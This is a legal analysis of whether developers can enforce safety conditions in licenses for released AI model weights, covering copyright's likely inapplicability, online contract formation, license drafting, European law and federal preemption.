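# Legal means of binding users to safety conditions on released AI model weights

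## Released weights and what copyright would have supplied

Released weights are the trained numerical parameters of an AI model, which the developer publishes so that others can download, run and modify them. Many developers attach safety conditions that forbid dangerous uses of the model or require a safeguard to stay in place. The license for Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator from Stability AI, forbids using the model to harass people or to spread verifiable falsehoods in order to harm them. The license for Meta's Llama 2 language model came with an acceptable use policy that listed prohibited uses.

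It is uncertain whether safety conditions on released weights bind anyone. Software publishers ordinarily enforce their licenses through copyright, but copyright probably does not cover weights. A developer who wants to enforce the conditions must therefore rely on contract, trade secret and unfair competition law, computer misuse law, the terms of the platforms that host models, export controls, and statutes that regulate users directly. Each replaces part of what copyright would have done.

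### What a weight file contains

A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output by running billions of arithmetic operations, and the weights are the numbers used in those operations. Training starts from random values and adjusts them automatically until the model predicts its training data well. The resulting file does nothing on its own. Programmers write a separate, much smaller program, the inference software, that loads the weights and carries out the operations. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025), the most thorough legal study of these licenses, weights usually come in an interoperable format, and anyone who has them can usually rewrite the inference software without much trouble.

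A developer that keeps its weights private and sells access through a website can monitor accounts and close them. It loses that control when it publishes the weights, because every downloader then has a complete working copy and can change the weights, including those that make the model refuse harmful requests. Henderson and Lemley cite an experiment in which pruning three percent of the weights removed the safety guardrails. People also re-upload models with the license altered or missing. In 2023 Meta tried to pull back unofficial copies of its first Llama model by sending takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US statute that gives websites a strong incentive to remove material when a copyright owner complains. Meta gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices.

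### What a copyright owner could do

Copyright gives its owner the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute a work, and anyone who does so without permission infringes. For weights, this right would give the publisher strong control over their use, since nobody can use a model without first copying it. A license would be permission to do what copyright otherwise forbids. The publisher would not need to show that a user had seen or accepted any terms to prove infringement, whereas a contract claim requires proof that the user agreed.

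The owner can also withdraw permission. If a license ends when the user breaks its terms, any later copying, including a new download, is normally infringement. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, note that US law allows a court to order an infringer to stop and to order the destruction of infringing copies. They are discussing suits against AI developers by the owners of books and songs, but a developer with a copyright in its own weights could ask for the same orders against a user.

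### Conditions and covenants

Even a valid copyright would not have let the publisher enforce every safety condition through an infringement suit. A license grants permission and usually also includes promises by the user. A condition, in the narrow legal sense, limits the permission, so someone who copies without meeting it infringes. A covenant is a promise separate from the permission. If the user breaks it, the permission remains intact and the publisher can sue only for breach of contract. Two US appeals court decisions show how courts distinguish conditions from covenants.

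The software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* controlled model trains, and Jacobsen gave it away under a public license. Berquist (2008), in *Breach of Conditions in Free and Open Source Software Licenses*, recounts that Katzer copied and modified some of the files without describing the changes or including the license information. The trial court thought this might be a breach of contract but not infringement, so it refused a preliminary injunction. The Federal Circuit vacated that ruling in 2008. The license granted its rights "provided that" users met its terms, and Campbell (2008) explains that courts generally read those words as creating a condition. Out-Law News reported that the court also rejected the defendants' argument that copyright could not protect a transaction in which no money changed hands. This matters here because most released weights are free. On remand, the trial court again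 refused the preliminary injunction, this time for lack of evidence of harm.

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *MDY Industries, LLC v. Blizzard Entertainment, Inc.* (2010) supports the opposite conclusion. MDY sold Glider, a program that played the online game World of Warcraft on the user's behalf. Blizzard, the game's publisher, banned such bots in its terms of use and argued that players who used them infringed its copyright. The court held that breaking a license term can be infringement only if the act exceeds the license's scope and involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. According to Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions versus Contract Covenants* (2011), the court treated the ban on bots as a covenant because Glider neither copied nor altered the game. A computer does copy a game into memory whenever it runs, but the court declined to rely on that copying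 because a software owner could then convert any "disfavored conduct" into infringement (quoted in Terekhov's *MDY v. BLIZZARD*, a 2010 post to a free-software mailing list).

Safety conditions fall on both sides of this line. A license might let people distribute modified versions of a model provided that they keep a content filter in place. Copyright reserves modification and distribution to the owner, so the filter requirement could work as a true condition. A ban on using the model to plan an attack would be a covenant under *MDY*, whatever the license called it, because planning an attack copies nothing. The court rejected the argument that having the software in the computer's memory during the banned use was enough. The publisher could still write the license to end on breach and sue over later copying, but that is slower and requires learning of the breach. The Ninth Circuit's rule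 does not bind courts in the rest of the country, but the circuit includes California, where many of these disputes would start.

### Why weights probably fall outside US copyright

US copyright requires a human author. In 2023 guidance, the Copyright Office said that a person must have exercised "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its expressive elements, and it compared a user's prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. Courts in the District of Columbia have upheld its refusal to register works made solely by machines, and by March 2026 the Supreme Court had declined to take up the matter, according to the encyclopedia entry *Artificial intelligence and copyright*. Henderson and Lemley apply this reasoning to training, where developers choose the data and the method but an automatic process, rather than a person, sets the values of the weights.

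Training a model seems closer to commissioning an artist than to taking a photograph. A developer could argue that the Supreme Court accepted photographs as authored works in 1884, even though a photographer does not place each grain on the film. But a photographer composes an image and can see whether the print matches it. A developer knows roughly how it wants the model to behave, but has no idea what any given weight should be.

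The other objection is that weights are functional. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes any procedure, process, system or method of operation from protection, and a weight file in effect specifies a calculation. On its own, this objection is the weaker of the two, because all software is functional. The cases that deny protection mostly concern someone who copied an interface or another functional element and rewrote the rest, whereas people who download a model copy the whole file.

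Weights can be compared to object code, the string of ones and zeros that a processor executes. Courts have treated copying object code as infringement since *Apple v. Franklin* in 1983, even though people cannot read it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which is about free speech, also compares weights to object code because both are instructions to a machine. Lemley and Cooper observe that the statutory definition of a computer program, a set of instructions used in a computer "to bring about a certain result", is broad enough to include at least some weights, but they add that the statute never connects this definition to what copyright protects. Henderson and Lemley respond to the analogy by pointing out that a compiler translates object code from source code a programmer wrote, so the object code preserves the programmer's expression, whereas weights are not translated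 from any such original. The analogy therefore answers the objection that weights are unreadable numbers, but not the objection that they lack an author.

A developer might instead argue that its training set is a protected compilation. US law protects an original selection or arrangement of material, even material that someone else owns, if it shows a little creativity. In *Feist* (1991), the Supreme Court refused protection to an ordinary telephone directory because it lacked that creativity. Most training sets begin with an automated crawl of the web, which automated filters then thin out, and taking everything available is not a creative selection. Some developers do choose deliberately what to keep, and those choices might earn a thin copyright in the dataset. That copyright would extend to the weights only if they were substantially similar to the protected selection. The weights are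 numbers that the whole dataset has adjusted to varying degrees, and they hardly resemble the choice of what to include.

A more ingenious reply relies on the fact that models memorize parts of their training data. A developer could write a text, train the model until it memorized the text, and then claim that everyone who copies the weights copies the text. This looks more plausible now than in 2025, when Henderson and Lemley called it technically dubious. Lemley and Cooper report that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has memorized the first Harry Potter book so thoroughly that, given 50 tokens (words or fragments of words) from anywhere in it, the model produces the next 50 exactly with a probability above 95 percent. They think a court would probably find that the model contains a copy of the book, in which case each copy of the weights is also a copy of the book. They also consider it very difficult,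 perhaps impossible, to remove memorized material from a model completely, so a downloader could not easily get rid of the developer's text.

Two obstacles remain. A court might well excuse a copy that nobody extracts, either as trivial or as fair use, and Lemley and Cooper describe both defenses. The developer would also be making an argument that any novelist or songwriter whose work its model had memorized could use against it. Developers that publish weights are the most exposed to such claims, because publishing weights means making copies of them. A large developer's lawyers seem very unlikely to agree to make the argument, although a small developer with a fully licensed training set might.

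The accompanying inference software is the part of the package most likely to be copyrighted, but a user can load the weights with other software. If the developer deliberately made the format incompatible, others would reverse-engineer it, relying on *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that reimplementing a software interface was fair use. License terms tied to the code bind only the people who keep using it, so someone who wants to break a safety condition has a reason to switch.

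### Europe, the United Kingdom and patents

EU copyright law presents the same difficulties. *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog, regards functionality as the hardest to overcome, because the EU Court of Justice has held that expression dictated by technical function is not original. As an alternative, the post proposes the EU's separate database right, which dates from 1996 and requires no creativity. It protects makers who invest substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database. For 15 years, they can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of those contents. Like copyright, the right applies even to people who have not agreed to any terms. If it covered weights, it could also reach fine-tuned versions, and the post argues that it would provide a way to enforce license conditions other than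 through contract.

To qualify for the EU database right, the weights must first be a database, meaning a collection of independent items that are systematically arranged and individually accessible. Any single weight can be looked up, but it means nothing on its own. The post relies on a 2015 decision in which the court treated a topographic map as a database and considered whether the extracted items had value for interested third parties. The comparison is weak because a single weight has little value to anyone. The investment test is harder for developers to meet. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the Court of Justice counted money spent on finding and collecting existing materials but not money spent on creating them, and training looks like creation. The post argues that the weights represent information already present in the training data, so training collects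 and structures it. That is arguable, but the values did not exist until training produced them, and a court following the 2004 case would probably say so. Only makers based in the EU can hold the right, which also excludes US and Chinese developers.

UK law assigns an author to computer-generated works. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author is whoever undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work", a description that fits a developer well. The developer would still have to show that weights are a literary work, a category that includes computer programs and tables, and that they are original. Showing originality is difficult because courts define it as an author's own intellectual creation. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on abolishing the rule for computer-generated works, so anyone planning to rely on it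 should check that it is still in force. The UK also has its own version of the database right, for UK makers, with the same problem about creation.

Patents help little in any country. A patent covers an invention, such as a new training method or an efficient way of running a model. Its owner must describe the invention, apply for the patent and have it examined, country by country. A patent does not cover a set of numbers such as model weights; the Federal Circuit held in 2014 that data as such is not patentable subject matter. A developer with a patent on a technique needed to run its model could sue unlicensed users, but rivals and hobbyists can usually run a model in more than one way.

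### What courts and officials have decided

Recent rulings that mention weights mostly concern whether weights contain copies of other people's works. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained memorized song lyrics, in a suit by the German music rights society GEMA. The same month, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. The Munich judgment is under appeal, Lemley and Cooper note, and the London one was too as of February 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026). The Munich court also issued a preliminary ruling on July 31, 2026, in a case about the music generator Suno, which *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026) discusses. The US Copyright Office said in a 2025 report that weights can be copies of the works they contain. None of this gives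 a developer any rights, because if a model contains a copy of a song, the claim belongs to the songwriter.

One court has dealt with a developer's rights in its own parameters. On March 31, 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, against a company whose photo app used a nearly identical model for turning faces into cartoon characters. The court protected the model's architecture and parameters under unfair competition law, not copyright law (National Law Review, *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*, 2025).

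No court in the United States, the EU or the UK has ruled on whether a developer owns copyright in the weights it trained, so people who draft licenses are hedging. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation said in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that a weight file is "basically data" with no copyrightable works in it. OpenMDW 1.1, the model license that the foundation released in May 2026, grants copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights together, so that it covers whichever of them exist. This approach suits a permissive license, which only has to give rights away, but a restrictive license needs the underlying right to exist.

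A developer can still claim copyright in its weights, and a takedown notice will sometimes work because nobody contests it. But in the United States the owner of a domestic work must apply to register it before suing, and the Copyright Office expects applicants to disclose and disclaim machine-generated material, so the developer's own application would record the weakness in its claim before the case began.

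### Four questions for every instrument

Each of the alternatives to copyright needs testing on the same four points. Copyright's own answers, had weights qualified, give the standard of comparison.

1. Who is bound? Copyright binds everyone who copies, adapts or distributes the work, including people who got it from a stranger and never saw the license.
2. What must the developer prove? Ownership of a valid copyright and an act of copying that the license did not cover. The copier's knowledge or intent does not matter to liability.
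3. What can a court or agency order? An injunction, destruction of the copies, and damages. For works registered in time, US law allows up to $30,000 per work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful.
4. Where does it reach? US copyright law generally stops at the US border, but under the Berne Convention most countries protect foreign works on the same terms as their own, so the owner can sue where the copying happened, under local law.

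## Making a downloader agree to the conditions

Without copyright, a developer's most direct way to enforce safety conditions is a contract. To bring a contract claim, the developer must show that a particular downloader had notice of the terms and did something that counted as accepting them. It also has to know who that downloader was and which version of the terms they accepted.

A contract can exist even if the weights are free. US and English courts expect each side to give something, and the developer gives access to the file in return for the user's promises. But this exchange works only while the developer controls access. If nobody owns the weights, a person who already has them gains nothing by accepting a license and can ignore it. The developer therefore has to get the user's agreement before the download starts.

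### Notice and assent after *Chabolla*

In January 2020, Katherine Chabolla bought a trial subscription from ClassPass, which sells access to gyms and fitness classes. She later sued over renewal charges, and ClassPass argued that its online Terms of Use required arbitration. A Ninth Circuit panel held 2–1 in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025) that she had never agreed to those terms. The majority applied California law and saw no difference in New York law that would change the result.

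US courts classify online terms by how the user accepts them. A browsewrap treats use of a site as acceptance, and courts consistently refuse to enforce it. A clickwrap presents the terms and makes the user click or tick a box to agree, and courts routinely enforce it. A stricter version, the scrollwrap, makes the user scroll through all the terms before agreeing. A sign-in wrap, which falls between browsewrap and clickwrap, links to the terms and warns that an action such as signing up counts as accepting them, but doesn't require the user to open them. A court will enforce a sign-in wrap if the notice was reasonably conspicuous and the user did something that unambiguously showed assent.

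ClassPass lost because of how its sign-up screens were designed. The first screen said that clicking "Continue" meant agreeing to the terms, but in the smallest type on the page and below a "Sign up with Facebook" button, where someone entering an email address had no reason to look. The second said that "signing up" meant agreement, although its only button read "Continue". The third put the words "I agree to the Terms of Use" above a button marked "Redeem now" without saying that clicking the button meant agreeing. A sentence saying so, and naming the button, would have removed the ambiguity. The majority declined to count the three screens together as adequate notice, because "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one". Judge Bybee dissented because he thought that three notices and three clicks were enough, and that the majority was rejecting designs the court had previously approved.

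The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in April 2025 in *Godun v. JustAnswer*, though one judge urged it to reconsider its approach (Fenwick, *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*). In *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation* (2026), Goldman wrote that the two rulings upended decades of law and pointed to scrutiny that most existing sign-in wraps would fail. Other courts are more lenient. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Circuit Courts Provide Contrasting Perspectives on the Enforceability of Sign-In Wrap Agreements* (2025) contrasts the two rulings with *Dhruva v. CuriosityStream*, in which the Fourth Circuit enforced a sign-in wrap. In an earlier post, *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation* (2025), Goldman called the whole "wrap" classification "trash" and wanted courts to abandon it.

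A developer can avoid most of this uncertainty by using a clickwrap. Henderson and Lemley consider the requirements for a valid online contract minimal and think any AI company could meet them. The court in *Chabolla*, however, asks whether the transaction suggests a continuing relationship, because people who register for an account expect terms, while people who make a single purchase have less reason to look for them. Downloading a free file once is closer to the single purchase, so the developer has to put the terms in front of the user.

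### A gated page, a script and a plain link

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lets a publisher gate a repository so that visitors must log in and request access before they can download the files. If the page displays the conditions above a button that says "I accept these terms", it is a clickwrap. Henderson and Lemley report that the official repositories for Llama and Stable Diffusion work this way. A gate that only collects a name and email address beside a link to the license is a sign-in wrap, and its validity depends on the placement and wording of the notice, which ClassPass got wrong. Many licenses put the safety conditions in a separate policy, behind a second link. Courts will usually treat a clearly identified document as part of the contract, but listing the main prohibitions on the gate itself is safer.

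Engineers often download models with a typed command rather than through a web page. The page for Google's *Gemma 4 31B*, for example, gives a command that passes a secret account token to Hugging Face and starts a server with the model loaded. If a repository is gated, the token works only after the account holder has accepted the terms in a browser, so the contract depends on that earlier click. But the token identifies only an account, and a colleague, a build server or an AI agent may be using it. The click binds an employer only if the employee had, or appeared to have, authority to accept the terms on its behalf. The fact that software did the downloading is a poor defense by itself, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has enacted, allows software to form contracts for the people who deploy it.

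If the repository is not gated, the same kind of command fetches the weights without showing any terms. The download may include a license file, much like a license inside a software box. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced such a license, but the program there displayed the terms on screen, and the buyer could have returned it for a refund. A weight file displays nothing when it runs, and many users never open the license file.

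A plain link to the file is weaker still. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), users clicked a button to download a free program without scrolling down to a reference to its license. The Second Circuit held that they had not accepted the license by clicking. Henderson and Lemley also cite a 2024 ruling in which a California federal court rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, which had collected public Facebook and Instagram posts without logging in.

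Terms can bind a user who actually knows about them, even if the page presents them badly. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the Second Circuit enforced posted terms against a company that queried a database every day and admitted that it knew the terms. A developer could likewise send its terms to a company that keeps fetching new releases from an open link. But most users need to download a model only once, and a letter sent after that is too late.

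### Recording who agreed, and to what

The party that relies on an online agreement has to prove it. ClassPass submitted images of pages "in substantially the same form" as the ones Chabolla saw three years before the suit, and she did not dispute them. A developer should expect a defendant to dispute such evidence, so it should store the gate page as it looked when the user accepted the terms, the full text of those terms, the account, the time of the click and an identifier for the exact model files the user was given access to.

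It is harder to prove who accepted the conditions than to prove that someone clicked to accept them. A user may open a free account under a false name. Lying about identity does not normally cancel the user's promises, but it may leave the developer with nobody to sue. Checking an institutional email address or approving requests by hand gives better evidence of identity, but it delays access and turns away some legitimate users. The people most likely to plan serious misuse also have the most reason to lie, so the developer mainly obtains enforceable promises from companies, universities and others who use their real names.

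Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) gives a web address for its most recent version. If Meta edits that page, a user who accepted the policy in April has still accepted only the April text. The Ninth Circuit held in *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007) that a company cannot change a contract simply by posting new terms on its website. A developer that discovers a new danger after release would therefore need new agreement from users who already have the weights, and they have little reason to give it. The developer can ask again when it releases a new version of the model.

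*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes a license generator that deals with part of the version problem. The generator gives every license a unique identifier and records the exact revision of the template used. A developer can store that identifier with each acceptance and later show a court the text the downloader accepted.

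### Standard terms in the EU and the UK

European courts also treat a click as acceptance of terms. The EU Court of Justice held in *El Majdoub* (2015) that a business buyer could accept a seller's jurisdiction clause by clicking if the buyer could print and save the terms beforehand. In *Parker-Grennan v. Camelot* (2024), the English Court of Appeal held that a lottery player had accepted the operator's online terms by clicking, although she had not read them in full. Once the terms are accepted, the law differs for consumers and businesses.

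A consumer is an individual acting outside their trade or profession, such as a hobbyist who runs a model at home. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to the consumer's detriment. Written terms must be in plain language, and the consumer gets the benefit of any doubt about their meaning. The directive's examples of terms that may be unfair include terms the consumer had no real chance to read before the contract, and terms that let the supplier change the contract without a valid reason stated in it. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 uses essentially the same test and a similar list.

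A court should have no trouble upholding a ban on designing weapons, since a consumer has no legitimate interest in doing so. A ban on "disparaging" people is more doubtful, and a court would probably read it narrowly. The provisions least likely to be upheld are those that let a developer rewrite its use policy or end the license at will.

Businesses get less protection because the directive does not cover them, and national laws vary. German courts reject standard terms between businesses if they put the other side at an unreasonable disadvantage. The UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 mostly restricts clauses that exclude or limit liability, so it has little effect on clauses about how a model may be used. English courts require a party to draw special attention to unusually onerous terms, but a prominent list of prohibited uses should meet that requirement. A safety condition is therefore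 easier to enforce against a company than against a hobbyist, and a company is also easier to identify.

### What current licenses forbid

A behavioral-use license permits people to use a model but forbids particular kinds of conduct. The best-known family is the Responsible AI License, or RAIL. Its "OpenRAIL" versions allow free commercial reuse subject to the use restrictions, according to the initiative's website, Responsible AI Licenses. Meta puts its restrictions in a separate policy. Its *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* and *Llama 3.2 Community License* both require users to obey applicable law and "adhere to the Acceptable Use Policy". Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* expressly make a list of prohibited uses part of the agreement. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that its newest models would instead use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license with no such list.

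McDuff and colleagues compare the harassment clauses of three licenses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares how several developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, structure their restrictions. The Llama wording below is from the policy for Llama 2 and 3.

| License | Where the restrictions are | What they forbid |
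|---|---|---|
| Llama | In a policy that the license requires users to follow | To "engage in, promote, incite, or facilitate the harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying" of people |
| Gemma before version 4 | In a policy that forms part of the terms | "Facilitating methods of harassment or bullying to intimidate, abuse, or insult others" |
| BigScience OpenRAIL-M | In the license | "To defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" |
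| DeepSeek's own license | In an attachment to the license | Military uses, inappropriate content, and misuse of personal data, among others |
| Qwen (Alibaba), mostly Apache 2.0 | In a separate policy on Alibaba's website | Nothing in the license itself |

Llama's clause is the most definite of the three on harassment, because threats and harassment are familiar legal concepts and its verbs make clear that helping someone else counts. Gemma's clause includes insults, which would cover a good deal of satire. The BigScience clause bans disparagement, and on a literal reading a restaurant critic who used the model to polish a bad review would break it. DeepSeek's ban on military use clearly covers an army that selects targets with the model, but a court would have to decide whether it also covers a hospital run by that army. A court would have almost no standard for applying the word "inappropriate".

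The licenses also provide different remedies for a breach. According to Chae and colleagues, Llama's license terminates, while Gemma's, DeepSeek's and Stable Diffusion's give the developer the right to restrict usage. A developer can restrict usage only when it runs the model itself, so a license for released weights should have the user promise to stop using and distributing the model after a breach, as the draft license in Chae and colleagues' paper does.

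### Writing a clause that a court can apply

Kate Downing, a lawyer who specializes in open-source licensing, argued in 2023 that the vagueness of the RAIL restrictions would probably make some of them unenforceable. Mitchell (2023), in *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops*, replied that contract law has no rule making vague restrictions unenforceable. Due process prevents a government from punishing people under a hopelessly vague criminal statute, but people choose to enter contracts, and courts try to work out what they agreed to. Courts look at dictionaries, context and the rest of the document, and as a last resort interpret an unclear term against the party that drafted it. A court will declare the whole contract void for indefiniteness only when a term is so unclear and so important that it casts doubt on whether there was a deal at all.

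Mitchell is right about the doctrine, and an unclear ban on harassment will rarely be void. As evidence of how companies behave, he also cites the programmer Douglas Crockford, who released software on the condition that people use it for good and not evil. IBM repeatedly asked him for waivers instead of ignoring the condition. That evidence applies less well to weights. A company that ignores a software license risks a copyright claim, and if the license is void, the company has no permission to copy the software. But if the weights have no copyright, a void contract leaves the user free to use them without conditions.

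Vagueness also makes it harder to get an order. Under Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction must describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. A judge could not simply order a defendant to stop disparaging others. The license should be almost specific enough to copy into the order. The BigScience clause could become:

> You must not use the Model, or a model made from it, to:
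> (a) publish a statement of fact about an identifiable person that you know to be false and that would seriously damage their reputation;
> (b) threaten an identifiable person with physical harm; or
> (c) send messages to a person who has told you to stop, unless the law requires you to send them.

A court could decide most disputes under this version from the messages and the date of a request to stop. Showing that a user knew a statement was false would still require evidence about the user, but judges regularly decide that question. The revision drops disparagement completely and misses some harassment, such as a campaign in which a thousand people each send one cruel message. The drafter could add a clause for coordinated campaigns, which is better than relying on "otherwise harass" because a defendant would argue that the phrase was too unclear to include them.

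The same approach works for safeguards. A clause can require anyone offering the model to the public to run a named content filter on every output, and the developer can test compliance from outside. If the clause only says "use appropriate safety measures", the parties could argue about what is appropriate.

### Permissive licenses with a separate policy

Alibaba releases Qwen under a permissive Apache license but also has a restrictive policy that conflicts with it. Chae and colleagues found that neither the license nor the model cards, which describe each model on its download page, mention the policy. A user who follows the license has no reason to know that the policy exists, so the policy is a browsewrap at best.

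Adding a link would not fully solve the problem. Section 2 of Apache 2.0 grants a perpetual and irrevocable permission to copy, modify and distribute the work. Section 4 sets conditions on redistributing it, such as including the license and marking changed files, but none on using it. Chae and colleagues conclude that this leaves no legal room for a separate use policy. That seems too strong if the publisher makes users click to accept both documents, because a person can have permission to copy a file and still promise not to do certain things with it. But the user would reply that the publisher gave an unconditional license and that the policy was only guidance, and it would help the user's case that the publisher wrote both documents.

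A sentence stating that the policy prevails over the Apache license would settle which terms apply to people who clicked to accept. They could still pass the weights on with a copy of the Apache license, and the next recipient would see only the permissive terms. Chae and colleagues propose a revised license that attaches the policy as an exhibit, applies it despite the broad grant of rights, and lets the publisher terminate the license for a material breach. The revised license would no longer be open source, because the Open Source Definition forbids restrictions on fields of use, so a developer has to choose between the open-source label and binding safety conditions. The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW license is permissive, and according to LexBlog its main requirement is that people who redistribute a model keep the license and the original notices.

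### How common restrictive terms are

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026, of which 425 stated a license. Permissive licenses covered 307 models, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Only 106 models, or 21.2 percent, had an acceptable use policy: 89 under custom licenses such as Llama's and 17 under Gemma's. The count excludes Alibaba's Qwen models, another 19.2 percent of the sample, because their model cards do not mention Alibaba's policy. Including them would nearly double the total but add few enforceable promises. Google switched to Apache for Gemma 4 after the sample was taken, which will probably lower the share of models with a policy as users move to the new version.

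Restrictions are rarer across the site as a whole. McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models, almost 650,000 of which had a license. Behavioral-use licenses covered 12.1 percent and standard open-source licenses 61.5 percent. They describe adoption as increasing, but they also cite an earlier study by some of the same researchers that found the share had passed 20 percent within 18 months of mid-2022. The number of restricted models may well have grown while their share fell. Neither study counts how many downloads went through a page that required acceptance, so the share of users with a binding contract could be much lower than these figures suggest.

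### The dispute over behavioral-use licenses

Supporters of these licenses argue that standard licenses force a developer who wants to share a model but fears misuse to either release it without conditions or keep it private. The RAIL initiative, on its site Responsible AI Licenses, describes this as a moral dilemma that can hold back the sharing of research. McDuff and colleagues present behavioral-use clauses as a way out. As some evidence of demand, they report that people created 308 licenses with their generator in 14 months, with little publicity. They also note that PEReN, a French government center for digital regulation, prefers open models whose licenses forbid unethical use. Standard wording would make the clauses easier to understand and search for. But McDuff and colleagues concede that tools for detecting violations are "severely lacking", and warn that cynicism about the licenses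 may grow without such tools.

Open-source organizations doubt that the benefits justify giving up permissive terms. The Open Source Initiative's *On the emerging landscape of open AI* questions whether doing so is necessary and cites John Weitzmann of Wikimedia, who argued that use restrictions are ineffective. It also lists enforcement and the growing number of licenses as problems. In 2026 the Free Software Foundation went further and called RAILs nonfree and unethical, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*.

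The number of different restrictions makes compliance burdensome. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, found 127 distinct restrictions in the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which released their weights. Twenty-six policies named harassment, but only seven explicitly named weapons, although general bans on illegal use may cover them. A company that combines models from several developers has to check every list. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, advises companies to review the license before deployment, confirm that it allows their planned use and trace the history of modified weights. Honest companies have to pay for this review, while someone planning an attack will accept the terms and ignore them.

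Downing's worry about vagueness is therefore stronger as an objection to the burden on users than to the terms' validity. Mitchell himself says that broad terms have "splash damage", because cautious users stay well away from the boundary. That might be acceptable if it mostly deterred dangerous people, but they are the least likely to consult a lawyer. The objection is much weaker against a short list of specific prohibitions. An ordinary business knows without legal advice that it is not making a nerve agent, whereas a ban on disparaging others could affect anyone who publishes reviews or political commentary.

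## Whether copyright law overrides the contract

A user who validly clicks to accept safety conditions can still have a defense in a US court, because federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", some contracts. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, and US contract law is mostly state law. The defense is most useful for material that copyright does not protect. When Congress leaves something uncopyrightable, the public can usually copy it, and a contract against copying limits that freedom. Weights probably have no copyright, so a developer that sues on its license should expect the user to argue preemption.

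Express preemption comes from section 301(a) of the Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1976 to replace a mixture of state and federal copyright with a single federal system. Section 301(a) eliminates a state-law right if the work falls within the subject matter of copyright and the right is equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing. To decide whether a right is equivalent, most courts look for an extra element, which is something the plaintiff must prove that a copyright owner suing for infringement would not. This element must make the claim different in kind from an infringement claim.

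A court applies conflict preemption when enforcing a state-law right would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. This doctrine does not depend on section 301, so it can apply even if the right is not equivalent to copyright.

### *ProCD* and the contract as an extra element

ProCD spent more than $10 million compiling over 3,000 telephone directories into a database, which it sold on CD-ROM. Consumers paid about $150 and businesses paid more, so the consumer version came with a license that allowed only non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and resold the listings online for less than ProCD charged businesses. The Seventh Circuit assumed that copyright did not protect the database and enforced the license anyway.

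Easterbrook (1996), in *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg*, agreed that uncopyrightable data could fall within the subject matter of copyright, but held that a simple two-party contract creates nothing equivalent to copyright, which is "a right against the world", because a contract affects only the people who make it. A stranger who found the disc on the street could have copied the listings freely. He added that the license took nothing out of the public domain, because anyone could still copy the listings from the original directories.

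That last argument is weaker for weights, because a competitor can train another model but can get the same weights only from the developer's file or a copy of it. Easterbrook also declined to hold that every contract escapes preemption, since some might interfere with national objectives. Henderson and Lemley point out that the court never ruled on conflict preemption, although the parties had briefed it. A court that follows *ProCD* could therefore still use conflict preemption as a ground for refusing to enforce a license.

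### *Genius* and the split between circuits

Genius runs a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics. It alleged that LyricFind copied its transcriptions and licensed them to Google, which displayed them in search results. Genius had only a license to the lyrics from music publishers, so it could not sue for infringement and relied on its terms of service instead. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case in *Genius Media Group Inc. v. Google LLC* (2022).

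Genius argued that its transcriptions were too unoriginal to count as works of authorship. The court answered that lyrics are literary works and that section 301 covers every work of a type within copyright's subject matter, even if copyright does not protect it. Genius also argued that the user's agreement was an extra element. The court rejected this because the terms, as Genius had pleaded them, restricted only copying and reproduction, which copyright already governs. The court generally takes a restrictive view of extra elements and does not count a defendant's awareness or intent as one.

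The ruling is a summary order, so it is not binding precedent, and the court limited it to the facts Genius had pleaded. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. But the Second Circuit had already held that copyright law preempted a contract claim in a precedential decision, *Universal Instruments v. Micro Systems Engineering* (2019), and the Sixth Circuit takes a similar view.

| Federal circuits | How they treat contract claims under section 301 | Example |
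|---|---|---|
| Fourth, Fifth, Seventh, Eighth, Eleventh, Federal | A contract right is generally not equivalent to copyright | *ProCD* (1996) |
| Second, Sixth | A promise only to refrain from copying, distributing or displaying a work is unenforceable | *Wrench v. Taco Bell* (6th Cir. 2001) |
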